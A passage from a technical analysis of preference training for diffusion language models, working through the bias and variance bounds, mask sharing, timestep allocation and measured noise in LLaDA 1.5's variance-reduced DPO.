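The middle step uses Jensen's inequality again, since the square of an average error is at most the average squared error.

The factor of 4 is unnecessary. A random quantity has a smaller mean squared distance from its own average than from any other fixed number, so Var(ℓ̂) ≤ 𝔼(ℓ̂ − ℓ)² ≤ V. Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025) use this shorter argument in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*. They adapt LLaDA to data in which people rate single answers as good or bad, and they replace likelihoods with ELBOs as Zhu and colleagues do.

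The first inequality bounds the average absolute error, although Zhu and colleagues call it a bound on the bias. An estimate can be far off on every draw and still have no bias if the errors cancel. The preprint bounded the signed difference, and the later version puts the absolute value inside the average. This makes the theorem stronger, but it also makes the bias appear to be about √V, which is a large overestimate when the noise is small.

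A better bound follows from another property that they prove in the same appendix: log σ is 1/4-smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most a quarter of any change in the score. The loss therefore stays below a parabola that touches it at the true score:

$$-\log \sigma(\hat{s}) \le -\log \sigma(s) - \sigma(-s)\,(\hat{s} - s) + \tfrac{1}{8}(\hat{s} - s)^2$$

On averaging, the middle term disappears because ŝ is unbiased, and the last term becomes V/8. Together with Jensen's inequality this gives

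$$0 \le \mathbb{E}\,\hat{\ell} - \ell \le \frac{V}{8}$$

In the worked pair, the noise can raise the average loss from 0.61 to at most 0.73. The table compares the bounds with the actual values for Gaussian noise around a true score of 0.

| | Noise of SD 1: actual | Noise of SD 1: bound | Noise of SD 10: actual | Noise of SD 10: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed bias (V/8) | 0.11 | 0.125 | 3.36 | 12.5 |
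| Average absolute error (√V) | 0.40 | 1 | 3.99 | 10 |
| Loss variance (4V) | 0.27 | 4 | 34 | 400 |

When the noise is small, V/8 is close to the actual bias. When the standard deviation exceeds 8, √V is smaller than V/8 and is therefore the tighter upper bound.

The difference matters when choosing how many masked copies to average. Averaging eight independent copies divides V by 8, which reduces the √V bound by a factor of only 2.8 but the signed bias by a factor of about 7, from 0.11 to 0.015 in the example. *Biased Stochastic First-Order Methods for Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (2020) proves that, in general, the bias shrinks with the inverse square root of the inner sample size if the outer function only has a limited slope, and with the inverse of the sample size if the function is also smooth. The faster rate applies to the DPO loss because it is smooth.

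### How tight the bounds are

Two further theorems address whether the bounds have the right form. Zhu and colleagues replace the loss by its tangent line at the true score, a first-order Taylor approximation, and obtain

$$\mathbb{E}\big|\ell - \hat{\ell}\,\big| \approx \Theta\big(\sigma(-s)\sqrt{V}\,\big), \qquad \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat{\ell}\,\big) \approx \sigma(-s)^2\, V$$

Θ means "of the same order as", up to constant factors. The upper bound in the first result follows from the earlier argument. Proving the lower bound requires ruling out noise that is almost always tiny and very rarely enormous, so the proof assumes a finite kurtosis κ, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. The Paley-Zygmund inequality, a lower limit on how often a positive random quantity reaches a given share of its average, then shows that the mean absolute error of the score is at least 0.286/κ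 times √V. For Gaussian noise κ is 3, which gives 0.095√V. The true value is 0.80√V, so the bound is loose, but it is enough to show that the error is of order √V.

These results confirm that the error grows in proportion to √V and the variance in proportion to V. The constants in Theorem 1 can still be loose, because the factor σ(−s) can be small. A pair with a true score of 3 has σ(−3) = 0.047, and for small Gaussian noise its average absolute error is less than a twentieth of the bound. The variance formula works well at a standard deviation of 1, where it gives 0.25 and the actual value is 0.27. It is less accurate at 10, where it gives 25 and the actual value is 34.

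The linear approximation also removes the systematic inflation of the loss described at the start of this section, because a straight line has no curvature and the signed bias is therefore exactly zero. The theorem labelled as a tightness analysis of the bias thus concerns the typical size of the error. The inflation appears only in the next term of the expansion, which is at most V/8.

### From the loss to the gradient

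The parameters respond to the gradient of the loss, and its value matters only for monitoring. The gradient takes two applications of the chain rule. Since log σ(z) = −log(1 + e^(−z)), its derivative is

$$\frac{d}{dz}\log \sigma(z) = \frac{e^{-z}}{1 + e^{-z}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{z}} = \sigma(-z)$$

The frozen reference drops out of the gradient of ŝ, which leaves the formula from the training step in the last section:

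$$\nabla_\theta \hat{\ell} = -\sigma(-\hat{s})\, \nabla_\theta \hat{s} = -\beta\, \underbrace{\sigma(-\hat{s})}_{\text{weight}}\, \big[\nabla_\theta \hat{B}_\theta(y_w) - \nabla_\theta \hat{B}_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

In DPO with exact likelihoods, the weight is exact. Here it depends on random masks because it is computed from all the noisy ELBO estimates, including the two from the reference model.

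In the worked pair, the noise-free weight is σ(−0.17) = 0.46. Suppose only one of the four ELBO estimates differs from its average.

- The policy's masked copy of the worse answer hides only "Spain". The estimated score jumps to 3.14 and the weight falls to 0.04.
- The policy's copy hides only "is". The score is −0.46 and the weight is 0.61.
- The reference's copy of the worse answer hides only "Spain". The score is −1.05 and the weight is 0.74.

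The pair of answers and both models are the same in all these cases. In the last one, even if the policy's masked copies were identical to those of another training step, the update would still differ in size because of random sampling in the reference model, which training never changes. The reference's noise can change only the size of the pair's update, not its direction.

The policy's noise enters through both the weight and the bracket, and the two are correlated because they come from the same masks. When only "Spain" is hidden, the bracket contains a strong push to lower the probability of "Spain", multiplied by L/l = 4. The same draw shrinks the weight to 0.04, which nearly cancels the push. This correlation makes the average gradient differ from the gradient at the true score, even though each factor's noise may look harmless by itself.

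### Pairs that count by chance

When the noise is large, the weight is usually close to 0 or 1, and which one is almost random. For example, if the true score is 0, the correct weight is 0.5. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10, the weight falls below 0.1 when ŝ exceeds log 9 ≈ 2.2 and rises above 0.9 when ŝ is below −2.2. One or the other happens in 83% of draws, so in most training steps the noise determines whether the pair is nearly ignored or counted almost in full. At standard deviation 1, the weight is this extreme in fewer than 3% of draws.

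The average weight in this example is still 0.5, so the errors partly cancel over many similar pairs. This no longer holds if the policy already has a preference. The table gives the average weight for three true scores.

| True score | No noise | Noise of SD 1 | Noise of SD 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (ranked the wrong way) | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 0 (no preference) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 (already learned) | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.38 |

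Without noise, a pair with a score of −3 counts 20 times as much as a pair with a score of 3. With noise of standard deviation 10, it counts only 1.6 times as much. Much of the gradient then comes from pairs the model has already learned, which pushes the worse answers' ELBOs further down. Noise of this size brings DPO close to the unweighted objective that Rafailov and colleagues warned against.

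Sampling noise makes the weights on the preference pairs uneven, which reduces the effective sample size, defined as the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If all 350,000 of LLaDA 1.5's pairs had a true score of 0, noise with a standard deviation of 10 would reduce them to the equivalent of about 190,000 equally weighted pairs, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 to about 300,000. This calculation ignores the correlation between weight and gradient, but it suggests that random weights alone would probably slow learning rather than prevent it. Additional passes over the data would recover some of the lost signal, since a pair given almost no weight in one pass could get more in the next. LLaDA 1.5 made a single pass, so each pair's weight was drawn only once.

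Diffusion models of images have a related problem. In *Linear-DPO*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of gradient for these models and note that the multiplier on the score is often around 2,500, far above the values used for language. They attribute "highly volatile" weights to this multiplier and report that earlier methods used tiny learning rates, around 10⁻⁸, and clipped large gradients to compensate. They instead replace the sigmoid with the line 0.2x + 0.5, cut off at 1 and at a small positive floor. This would do little against noise in the score itself, because the line reaches its limits when the score is about 2.5 away from zero, and noise of standard deviation 10 goes beyond that in 80% of draws. The effect of the noise depends on its size relative to the width of the sigmoid, so β is a crude control, since halving it halves both the noise in the score and the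 differences between pairs that the weight is supposed to detect.

### The gradient theorem

Zhu and colleagues extend their analysis to the gradient under one extra assumption. The gradient of the loss on a single masked copy must have a length of at most some constant C, for every setting of the parameters, every answer and every timestep. The gradient of ŝ then has a length of at most C̃ = 2βC, because it is β times the difference of two such gradients. Their Theorem 4 is

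$$\mathbb{E}\big\|\nabla\ell - \nabla\hat{\ell}\,\big\| \le \frac{\tilde{C}}{4}\sqrt{V} + \sqrt{V_\nabla}, \qquad \mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\nabla\hat{\ell}\,\big) \le \frac{\tilde{C}^2}{8}\,V + V_\nabla$$

Here V_∇ is the variance of the gradient of ŝ, summed over all parameters, and tr Var is the same sum for the gradient of the loss. The proof replaces one factor at a time. Replacing the true weight with the estimated weight gives the first term, since the weight changes by at most a quarter of the change in the score. Replacing the true gradient of the score with the estimated one gives the second term.

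The published proof of the variance bound has a small flaw. It replaces the squared length of a sum of three vectors with the sum of their squared lengths, which omits cross terms that can be positive. Replacing V_∇ with 2V_∇ fixes this, by the same inequality (a + b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b² used earlier. The practical advice stays the same.

Zhu and colleagues call the assumption reasonable in practice. It cannot hold for the ELBO formula with the factor 1/t, because the gradient from a token hidden at a timestep near 0 is multiplied by an arbitrarily large number. The formula they train with has the factor L/l, which is at most L, so the assumption only requires a bound on the gradient of each token's log-probability. Such a bound is plausible over a short run with a low learning rate, because the parameters stay near their starting values, though C can still grow in proportion to the length of the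 answer. The theorem is useful for identifying the two variances that matter, but without a value for C it gives no numerical estimate of the error.

As in Theorem 1, the first inequality covers the typical size of the error and not the bias. The bias of the gradient obeys a simpler limit. If the weight were exact, noise in the gradient of ŝ would average out, because that gradient is unbiased. Only the error in the weight leaves something behind:

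$$\big\|\mathbb{E}\,\nabla\hat{\ell} - \nabla\ell\,\big\| = \big\|\mathbb{E}\big[(\sigma(-\hat{s}) - \sigma(-s))\,\nabla\hat{s}\,\big]\big\| \le \frac{\tilde{C}}{4}\sqrt{V}$$

The strongest theoretical reason to care about score variance is that noise in the score shifts the average update as well as slowing training, and more steps of the same kind repeat the shift. Noise in the direction of the update also slows training, but many small steps can average it away.

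Jindal and colleagues derive a similar bound on the gradient bias for single rated answers, with one term for noise in the weight and one for noise in the ELBO gradients. In their loss, however, the weight is the slope of the sigmoid, which is largest at a score of 0 and falls towards zero on both sides. Large noise therefore mostly reduces an answer's influence on the gradient. At a true score of 0 and a noise standard deviation of 10, the average weight drops to about a sixth of its noise-free value, whereas the average DPO weight stays at its noise-free value of a half.

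The two variances in the theorem can also change separately. The reference model contributes to V but not to V_∇, so cancelling its noise against the policy's makes the weights more reliable without changing the noise in the policy's own gradients. Using more masked copies reduces both variances.

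## Theory: three ways to reduce the noise

The error bounds in the last section all tighten when the score variance falls. VRPO lowers this variance by using more masked copies for each ELBO, giving every copy its own timestep, and running the policy and the reference on the same copies. The estimated score stays unbiased because the expected value of a sum does not depend on how its terms are correlated. Using more copies takes more computation, but the other two changes do not.

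### Two sources of variance in one ELBO

An ELBO estimate is random because the program draws a timestep and then draws which tokens to hide. Zhu and colleagues separate the two effects with the law of total variance, a standard identity for any random quantity A that depends on another random quantity T:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[A \mid T]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(A \mid T)\big]$$

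The first term measures how much the average of A changes with T. The second measures how much A still varies when T is fixed.

Let m(t) be the average estimate from a single masked copy at timestep t, and v(t) the variance of that estimate over maskings. Write V_time for the variance of m(t) over random timesteps, and V_mask for the average of v(t). If the program makes n_y copies at one timestep, their mean has average m(t) and variance v(t)/n_y, so by the identity its total variance is V_time + V_mask/n_y. The program then averages n_t groups of this kind with independent timesteps, which divides everything by n_t:

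$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat{B}\big) = \frac{V_{\mathrm{time}}}{n_t} + \frac{V_{\mathrm{mask}}}{n_t\, n_y}$$

Extra maskings at the same timestep reduce only the second term and leave V_time unchanged.

In the four-token example, the timestep corresponds to the number of hidden tokens. For "It is in France" under the reference, the average estimate is −0.54 with one token hidden, −1.36 with two, −2.45 with three and −3.69 with four. These four averages have variance V_time = 1.40. Estimates from maskings that hide the same number of tokens differ much less, and V_mask is 0.08. V_time and V_mask add up to the 1.48 from the first section.

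V_mask can also be larger than V_time. For "It is in Spain" under the policy, V_time is 1.21 and V_mask is 15.71, because with one token hidden the estimate depends almost entirely on whether that token is "Spain".

Long answers should look more like the France case. The estimate equals the answer's length L times the average log-probability of the hidden tokens. That average changes as more tokens are hidden, which contributes a variance that grows with L². Which tokens are hidden matters less, because an average over many hidden tokens is stable. If the tokens are roughly independent, V_mask grows only a little faster than L.

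Measurements agree with this. In *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization*, Rojas, Lin and colleagues (2025) split the variance of the ELBO in this way for 1,000 text samples from a web corpus and found that most of it came from the random timestep. The variance over maskings was highest near t = 0, roughly constant at intermediate timesteps, and zero for fully masked text, which has only one possible masking.

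### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose V_time = 6 and V_mask = 2, and the program uses eight masked copies. The second term is 2/8 = 0.25 however the copies are divided among timesteps, so only the number of timesteps matters.

| Timesteps × copies per timestep | From timesteps | From masking | Variance of the ELBO estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 4 × 2 | 1.50 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
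| 2 × 4 | 3.00 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
| 1 × 8 | 6.00 | 0.25 | 6.25 |

A single copy would have a variance of 8. Putting all eight copies at one timestep takes eight times the computation but removes only about a fifth of that variance. Spreading them over eight timesteps reduces it by a factor of eight.

One copy per timestep is optimal for any values of V_time and V_mask, because a new timestep takes no more computation than a repeated one. Either way, the program hides some tokens and runs the network once on the whole sequence. Repetition would make sense only if changing the timestep took extra computation. If it took c times as much as one network pass, the best number of copies per timestep would be the square root of c × V_mask/V_time. Here c is zero, so the best choice is the minimum of one copy. The split would make no difference only if V_time were exactly zero.

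The gradient of the ELBO is also an average over timesteps and maskings, so the same decomposition and optimum apply to it. Zhu and colleagues state that its variance falls in proportion to 1/n, which holds when the number of timesteps grows with n. If all the copies use the same timestep, the gradient's variance levels off, as the ELBO's variance does.

They also describe V_time and V_mask as fixed by the data and the masking process, and therefore impossible to reduce. But both depend on the model too. In the Spain example, the policy's V_mask is almost four times the reference's. V_time enters the formula only because the program draws its timesteps independently, and other ways of choosing timesteps, described below, remove most of it.

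### Sharing masks between policy and reference

The preference score contains two differences, one for each answer, between the policy's ELBO and the reference's. The variance of a difference depends on how the two estimates move together. With ρ for their correlation over random maskings of one fixed answer,

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat{B}_\theta - \hat{B}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat{B}_\theta\big) + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat{B}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) - 2\rho\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat{B}_\theta\big)\,\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat{B}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)}$$

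The score variance is β² times the sum of this expression over the better and the worse answer. With separate masks, ρ is zero and the two variances add, so if both equal W, the difference has variance 2W.

Evaluating the policy and the reference on the same timesteps and masked copies correlates their estimates, because a copy that hides most of an answer is hard for both models and a copy that hides one easy word is easy for both. The variance of the difference becomes 2W(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the two estimates. A correlation of 0.9 cuts this variance tenfold. A correlation of 0.999 cuts it a thousandfold, which reduces the score variance as much as using a thousand times more masked copies would.

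At the first training step, the policy is a copy of the reference, so the true score is 0. With shared masks, their ELBO estimates are identical on every draw, and the estimated score is also exactly 0. With separate masks and one copy per ELBO, the estimated score for the worked pair has a variance of 0.2² × 2 × (1.48 + 4.84) = 0.51, so it is typically off by 0.7.

Sharing masks can reduce the noise more than knowing the reference's ELBO exactly. The reference never changes, so one could compute its ELBOs in advance with a very large compute budget and remove almost all of its noise, but the policy's own noise, W, would remain. Shared masks leave 2W(1 − ρ), which is less than W when ρ exceeds one half, because the reference's noise then cancels part of the policy's.

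Sharing reduces the noise whenever the correlation is positive, because the subtracted term is then positive. Zhu and colleagues have to assume a positive correlation, which they argue is natural because the policy starts as a copy of the reference and the two respond similarly to the same text. They also report correlations above 0.999 during training, which the next section covers. The benefit would shrink if training moved the policy far enough from the reference.

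In the worked pair, the policy has already changed its prediction of "Spain" tenfold when only that word is hidden, which shows the effect of distance.

| | Correlation with shared masks | Variance of the difference, separate masks | Variance of the difference, shared masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is in France" | 0.98 | 2.45 | 0.09 |
| "It is in Spain" | 0.92 | 21.76 | 5.13 |

Sharing cuts the variance 26-fold on the better answer but only about fourfold on the worse one. The score variance falls from 0.97 to 0.21.

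The gain depends on the two estimates' standard deviations as well as their correlation. The formula 2W(1 − ρ) assumes equal variances. If the standard deviations differ, the square of their difference remains even when the correlation is perfect. On "It is in Spain", the policy's standard deviation is 4.1 and the reference's is 2.2, and the squared difference accounts for 3.7 of the remaining variance of 5.13. If the policy's standard deviation were only 5% larger than the reference's, a correlation of 0.999 would reduce the variance about 460-fold instead of a thousandfold.

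### Allocation when the masks are shared

Zhu and colleagues prove which allocation is optimal for a single ELBO. With separate masks, their result also applies to the score, because the score's variance is a weighted sum of the four ELBO variances. With shared masks, changing the allocation also changes the covariance between the policy's and the reference's estimates, so reducing the variance of each ELBO may not reduce the variance of their difference.

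The gap is easy to close. With shared masks, the difference is itself an average over masked copies. Each copy contributes a single number, the policy's estimate minus the reference's on that copy. The law of total variance therefore applies to these numbers directly:

$$\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat{B}_\theta - \hat{B}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) = \frac{D_{\mathrm{time}}}{n_t} + \frac{D_{\mathrm{mask}}}{n_t\, n_y}$$

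D_time and D_mask are the timestep and masking variances of the difference. For a fixed budget, only the first term depends on how the budget is split between timesteps and copies, so one copy per timestep is again optimal.

But sharing can change which source of noise is larger. For "It is in France" under the reference, the timestep causes 95% of the variance of the ELBO. For the difference between policy and reference on the same answer, it causes less than half (D_time is 0.042 and D_mask is 0.052), because most of the drift with the number of hidden tokens is common to both models and cancels.

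The next table gives the score variance of the worked pair for each combination. The true score is 0.17.

| Masked copies per ELBO | Separate masks | Shared masks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| 8, all at one timestep | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 8, each at its own timestep | 0.12 | 0.03 |

With all three techniques, the variance falls 37-fold and the standard deviation is 0.16, which is still about as large as the score. But the upward bias of the loss is at most 0.003.

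With sharing, a pair still requires 4n network passes, because every masked copy must go through both the policy and the reference. The program prepares half as many masked texts, but preparing them takes almost no time compared with running an 8-billion-parameter network. Zhu and colleagues correctly note on their project page that allocation and sharing improve results "without any additional cost", since both give a better estimate for the same number of passes.

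However, sharing masks does not reduce the noise in the policy's own gradient. At the first step, shared masks already make the score exact, so a budget of eight helps only by making the update direction less noisy.

### Common random numbers and antithetic variates

The LLaDA 1.5 paper calls mask sharing "antithetic sampling". In simulation and statistics, comparing two systems by running them on the same random inputs is usually called "common random numbers". For example, an engineer comparing two supermarket checkout layouts would simulate the same customers in both, so that the effect of a busy hour cancels out.

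Antithetic variates reduce the variance of an average of several estimates of one quantity. The method pairs each random input with its opposite, so if one estimate uses a random number u between 0 and 1, its partner uses 1 − u. When one estimate is too high, the other tends to be too low, and this negative correlation lowers the variance of their average. Common random numbers instead create a positive correlation between two quantities, which lowers the variance of their difference.

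Zhu and colleagues trace their method to antithetic variates but describe it as using shared randomness to reduce the variance of a difference, which is the definition of common random numbers. Their procedure doesn't reverse any random input, as antithetic sampling would, though their label could be defended by writing the difference as the policy's estimate plus the negative of the reference's, since those two terms are negatively correlated. Jindal and colleagues use both names in one paper, calling the technique "common random numbers" when they introduce VRPO and antithetic sampling when they analyse the variance.

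The distinction matters because the opposite technique is also used with diffusion language models. *DiffuCoder* (2025) presents coupled-GRPO, a reinforcement learning method for code generation that uses antithetic variates in the ordinary sense. It draws masked copies in pairs, at timesteps t and 1 − t, with complementary masks, so each token is hidden in exactly one of the two copies.

The four-token example shows why this helps. If one copy hides two tokens of "It is in France" and its partner hides the other two, exactly one of them hides "France". The two estimates are therefore −0.89 and −1.83, and their average is always −1.36. With two independent draws, half the time both copies hide "France" or neither does, and the average is then off by 0.47.

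Pairing opposite timesteps helps for a similar reason. Lightly masked copies give estimates above the ELBO of −2.01, and heavily masked copies give estimates below it. Averaging the mean estimates for one and four hidden tokens gives −2.11, and averaging those for two and three gives −1.91. Before masking noise, either pair is within 0.11 of the ELBO, whereas a single timestep can be off by up to 1.7.

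Coupled sampling and mask sharing can work together. The program can make the copies for one answer complementary, then run both the policy and the reference on all of them. The estimates it averages across copies are then negatively correlated, while the policy and reference estimates it subtracts are positively correlated. Zhu and colleagues say coupled sampling could complement VRPO, but they did not test the combination.

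### Further ways to lower the variance

#### Exact counts of hidden tokens

LLaDA 1.5 uses the steadier of the two ELBO formulas, which hides exactly l tokens. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind ESPO, also uses this formula and calls it the lower-variance version. The decomposition shows why its variance is lower. If each token is hidden independently with probability t, the number of hidden tokens varies even when t is fixed, and the factor 1/t does not correct for it. In an answer of 100 tokens at t = 0.1, independent masking hides 10 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 3. The estimate is roughly proportional to the number of hidden tokens, so this alone makes it vary by about 30%. The formula that hides exactly l tokens uses the factor L/l instead, so the weight always matches the number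 of tokens in the sum.

#### Dividing by length

Ou and colleagues note that the difference between two ELBOs typically grows in proportion to the length of the answer. They divide the difference by the length before using it in reinforcement learning, because the raw difference made training unstable. Doing the same in DPO would shrink the noise of long answers, but it would shrink their scores equally, so the signal-to-noise ratio would not improve. This would be equivalent to using a smaller β for long answers.

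#### Fixed timesteps

Rojas and colleagues, having found that most of the variance comes from the timestep, stop drawing it at random. The ELBO is the area under a curve, the average estimate m(t) plotted against t from 0 to 1. They found that the loss curve (the same curve with its sign reversed) is smooth, increasing and convex for many different prompts. Numerical integration can measure the area under such a curve from very few points. They use Gaussian quadrature, a standard rule that fixes the best points and weights in advance:

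$$\hat{B}(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, \hat{m}(t_i)$$

The t_i are the fixed timesteps, the w_i are their weights, and m̂(t_i) is the estimate from one random masking at t_i. The usual three-point rule on the interval from 0 to 1 uses t ≈ 0.11, 0.50 and 0.89, with weights 5/18, 4/9 and 5/18. Fixing the timesteps removes V_time from the variance formula, leaving only masking noise.

The weighted sum can be biased because it equals the area exactly only for simple curves, and drawing more masks at the same timesteps would not correct the error. With N points, Gaussian quadrature is exact for polynomials up to degree 2N − 1. The four-token example has a cubic curve, so two points give the exact ELBO of −2.01 on average. Longer answers have more complicated curves, but smoothness should keep the error small. Rojas and colleagues show that the squared bias shrinks as 1/N² under general conditions,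 and as 1/N⁴ or 1/N⁸ if the curve is smooth enough, depending on the integration rule.

They tested the estimator on 1,000 text samples, repeating each estimate 16 times and comparing it with a value computed from 1,024 random draws. Quadrature had lower error and lower variance than plain Monte Carlo with the same number of network passes, and two or three points gave most of the gain. They also trained four models on the Countdown puzzles with identical settings except for the ELBO estimator. The model trained with three fixed points clearly beat one trained with plain Monte Carlo and more passes. They chose Countdown because their method had helped most there, so the effect on other tasks may be smaller.

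It is less clear whether quadrature would help DPO as much, because the 1,000-sample test measured single ELBOs, whereas DPO with shared masks uses the difference between two. In the four-token example with four copies per ELBO, using each count of hidden tokens exactly once removes the timestep variance without adding bias, and cuts the variance of the reference's ELBO on "It is in France" from 0.37 to 0.02. With shared masks, it reduces the score variance of the worked pair only from 0.052 to 0.040, because sharing has already removed most of the timestep effect. The gain could be larger in long answers, where the timestep matters more.

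Fixed timesteps have two more drawbacks for training. The policy's gradient would come only from the chosen masking levels, while generation passes through all of them. The formula of Rojas and colleagues also hides each token independently, which brings back the noise from a varying number of hidden tokens. In a 256-token answer at t = 0.11, an average of about 28 tokens are hidden, with a standard deviation of 5. Hiding a fixed number of tokens at each timestep would remove that noise.

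A compromise is stratified sampling, which Zhu and colleagues mention as a classic technique but do not use. The program would divide the range from 0 to 1 into n equal intervals and draw one timestep from each. This keeps the estimate unbiased, covers every masking level during training, removes most of V_time, and takes the same compute as eight independent timesteps. They list adaptive timestep schedules among their open questions.

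#### Shared timesteps across answers

The score also subtracts the worse answer's difference from the better answer's, and Zhu and colleagues draw the timesteps for the two answers independently. Using the same timesteps for both could create a useful positive correlation there too. Jindal and colleagues use a loss that subtracts the batch average from each answer's score. They similarly suggest using the same random numbers for all answers in a batch, but had no time to test this.

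In the worked pair, using the same number of hidden tokens for both answers lowers the shared-mask score variance by 6%, from 0.209 to 0.196. But DPO pushes the two ELBOs in opposite directions. If the push is strongest at the same masking levels for both answers, the two differences become negatively correlated, and sharing timesteps would make the score noisier.

### The cost of eight copies

LLaDA 1.5 uses n = 8, with one masked copy at each of eight timesteps. Each preference pair therefore takes 32 network passes, 16 of them through the policy. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this is roughly eight times the computation of DPO with n = 1, or of DPO on a left-to-right model.

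The full training run took about 405 hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs, reportedly less than 0.5% of the compute used for pre-training. The published figures are consistent with this, since 405 hours is 0.3% of LLaDA 8B's 130,000 hours on H800 GPUs, a related chip. If the time scales with n, a run with one copy would have taken about 50 hours.

Comparing the extra computation with pre-training makes it look small, which is misleading for a team that downloads LLaDA's public weights and does no pre-training. That team's preference training takes eight times as much computation. Zhu and colleagues list the larger budget among their limitations as "a slight increase in computational overhead", which is hard to reconcile with their own factor of eight. Rojas and colleagues consider eight evaluations per likelihood a substantial overhead, although that is far fewer than the 128 samples that they say Nie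 and colleagues needed for reliable estimates.

Using several copies can also increase memory use. The weight σ(−ŝ) depends on the average over all copies, so the program must either keep the intermediate results of all 16 policy passes in memory until the score is computed, or compute the score first and then run the policy passes again for the gradient. The second option saves memory but takes more time.

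Adding copies also has diminishing returns. Going from one copy to eight removes 87.5% of the sampling variance, but going from eight to sixteen doubles the computation and removes only another 6.25% of the original variance. Zhu and colleagues did no hyperparameter search because they lacked the hardware, and their theory does not identify eight as the best number of copies.

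## Measurements of the variance during training

Zhu and colleagues measured the sampling noise on the real 8-billion-parameter model under six combinations of budget, allocation and mask sharing. They took 128 preference pairs, processed them in batches of 16, and repeated each calculation eight times with fresh random masks. The spread of the eight results measures the noise from the masks alone. The reference was LLaDA 8B Instruct, and the policy was a checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) from VRPO training, though they do not report the training step.

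They report the variance of the preference score, the loss and the gradient. Storing the gradient of every parameter for every repeat took too much memory, so they kept only the gradient of the feed-forward up-projection in the first of 32 transformer blocks. Its published dimensions are 4,096 by 12,288, which gives about 50 million weights, or 0.6% of the model. This layer's gradient is enough to compare configurations if the other layers respond similarly, but the size of its variance means little on its own.

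| Timesteps × copies per timestep | Masks shared | Score variance | Loss variance | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | yes | 44.0 | 0.087 | 13.0 |
| 4 × 1 | yes | 2.2 | 0.0031 | 2.5 |
| 8 × 1 | yes | 1.0 | 0.0026 | 1.6 |
| 2 × 2 | yes | 4.7 | 0.0073 | 2.5 |
| 1 × 4 | yes | 7.3 | 0.032 | 4.7 |
| 4 × 1 | no | 2183.7 | 62.0 | 10.6 |

LLaDA 1.5 uses the configuration in the third row. The six rows do not include naive ELBO-DPO, which uses one copy and separate masks. If its variance is four times that of the last row, as the 1/n law implies, it would be about 8,700.

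Zhu and colleagues give no error bars. If the noise were roughly Gaussian and similar in size on every pair, eight repeats on 128 pairs would determine the average score variance to within about 5%. If the program computed the loss and gradient variances once per batch, they are uncertain by about 20%, because there were only eight batches. These margins are too small if a few pairs or draws are much noisier than the rest.

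### The number of masked copies

Averaging n independent copies should divide the variance by n. This roughly holds for the gradient, whose variance falls 5.2-fold with four copies and 8.1-fold with eight, compared with one copy.

The score variance falls 20-fold from one copy to four and 2.2-fold from four to eight, while the rule predicts 4-fold and 2-fold drops. Multiplying each score variance by its number of copies gives the implied variance of a single copy, which is 44 in the one-copy test, 8.8 in the four-copy test, and 8.0 in the eight-copy test. The last two nearly agree, so the one-copy measurement is the outlier.

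The row with four copies at one timestep confirms this. Averaging four copies can reduce the variance at most fourfold, however the program allocates them. Those four copies have a variance of 7.3, so a single copy has a variance of at most 29, and no split between timestep noise and masking noise can produce 44.

One possible explanation is heavy tails, meaning that a few extreme draws account for much of the variance. If an answer has 500 tokens and the program masks only one, the weight L/l is 500. Suppose the policy and the reference differ by 1.9 in the log-probability of that token, about a sevenfold difference in probability. With β = 0.2, this moves the score by 190. One such draw among the 1,024 score estimates in the one-copy test would raise the average variance by about 35. But the tests with larger budgets drew more masked copies, so they were more likely to include such a draw.

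Different checkpoints could also explain it. If Zhu and colleagues measured each configuration on a policy from its own training run, the one-copy policy may have moved further from the reference, which would make the shared-mask score noisier but barely change the gradient noise. The loss variance also falls too fast, 28-fold from one copy to four, which fits this explanation. Both explanations are conjectures, and repeating the one-copy test on the other configurations' checkpoint would help distinguish them.

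*Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides some independent evidence of extreme draws. Liu, Wang and colleagues recorded ELBO estimates over 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, starting from LLaDA 8B Instruct. The variance was high and fluctuated throughout, with large outliers. Their method, which fixes 5% of the answer's tokens in advance and skips the last denoising steps, gave a lower median variance and fewer outliers.

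According to Liu and colleagues' proof, only the fixed tokens lower the variance, and fixing 5% of the tokens should lower the masking noise by about 5%. The drop they plot looks larger. The variance they measure may also include real differences between the sampled answers, which a method that changes the answers would affect. Their results therefore support the existence of outliers better than they support the explanation for removing them.

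### Timestep noise and masking noise

In a second test, Zhu and colleagues fixed the timestep instead of drawing it at random, used the same value for both answers, and again repeated each calculation eight times on 128 pairs.

| Fixed timestep | Score variance | Loss variance | Gradient variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.0015 | 16.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.0020 | 10.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.0019 | 8.0 |
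| 0.8 | 1.26 | 0.0037 | 7.8 |

All four gradient variances at fixed timesteps exceed the 2.5 measured with four random timesteps. This looks impossible at first, because fixing the timestep removes one source of noise. By the law of total variance, the average variance at a fixed timestep cannot exceed the variance with random timesteps if both estimates use the same number of copies.

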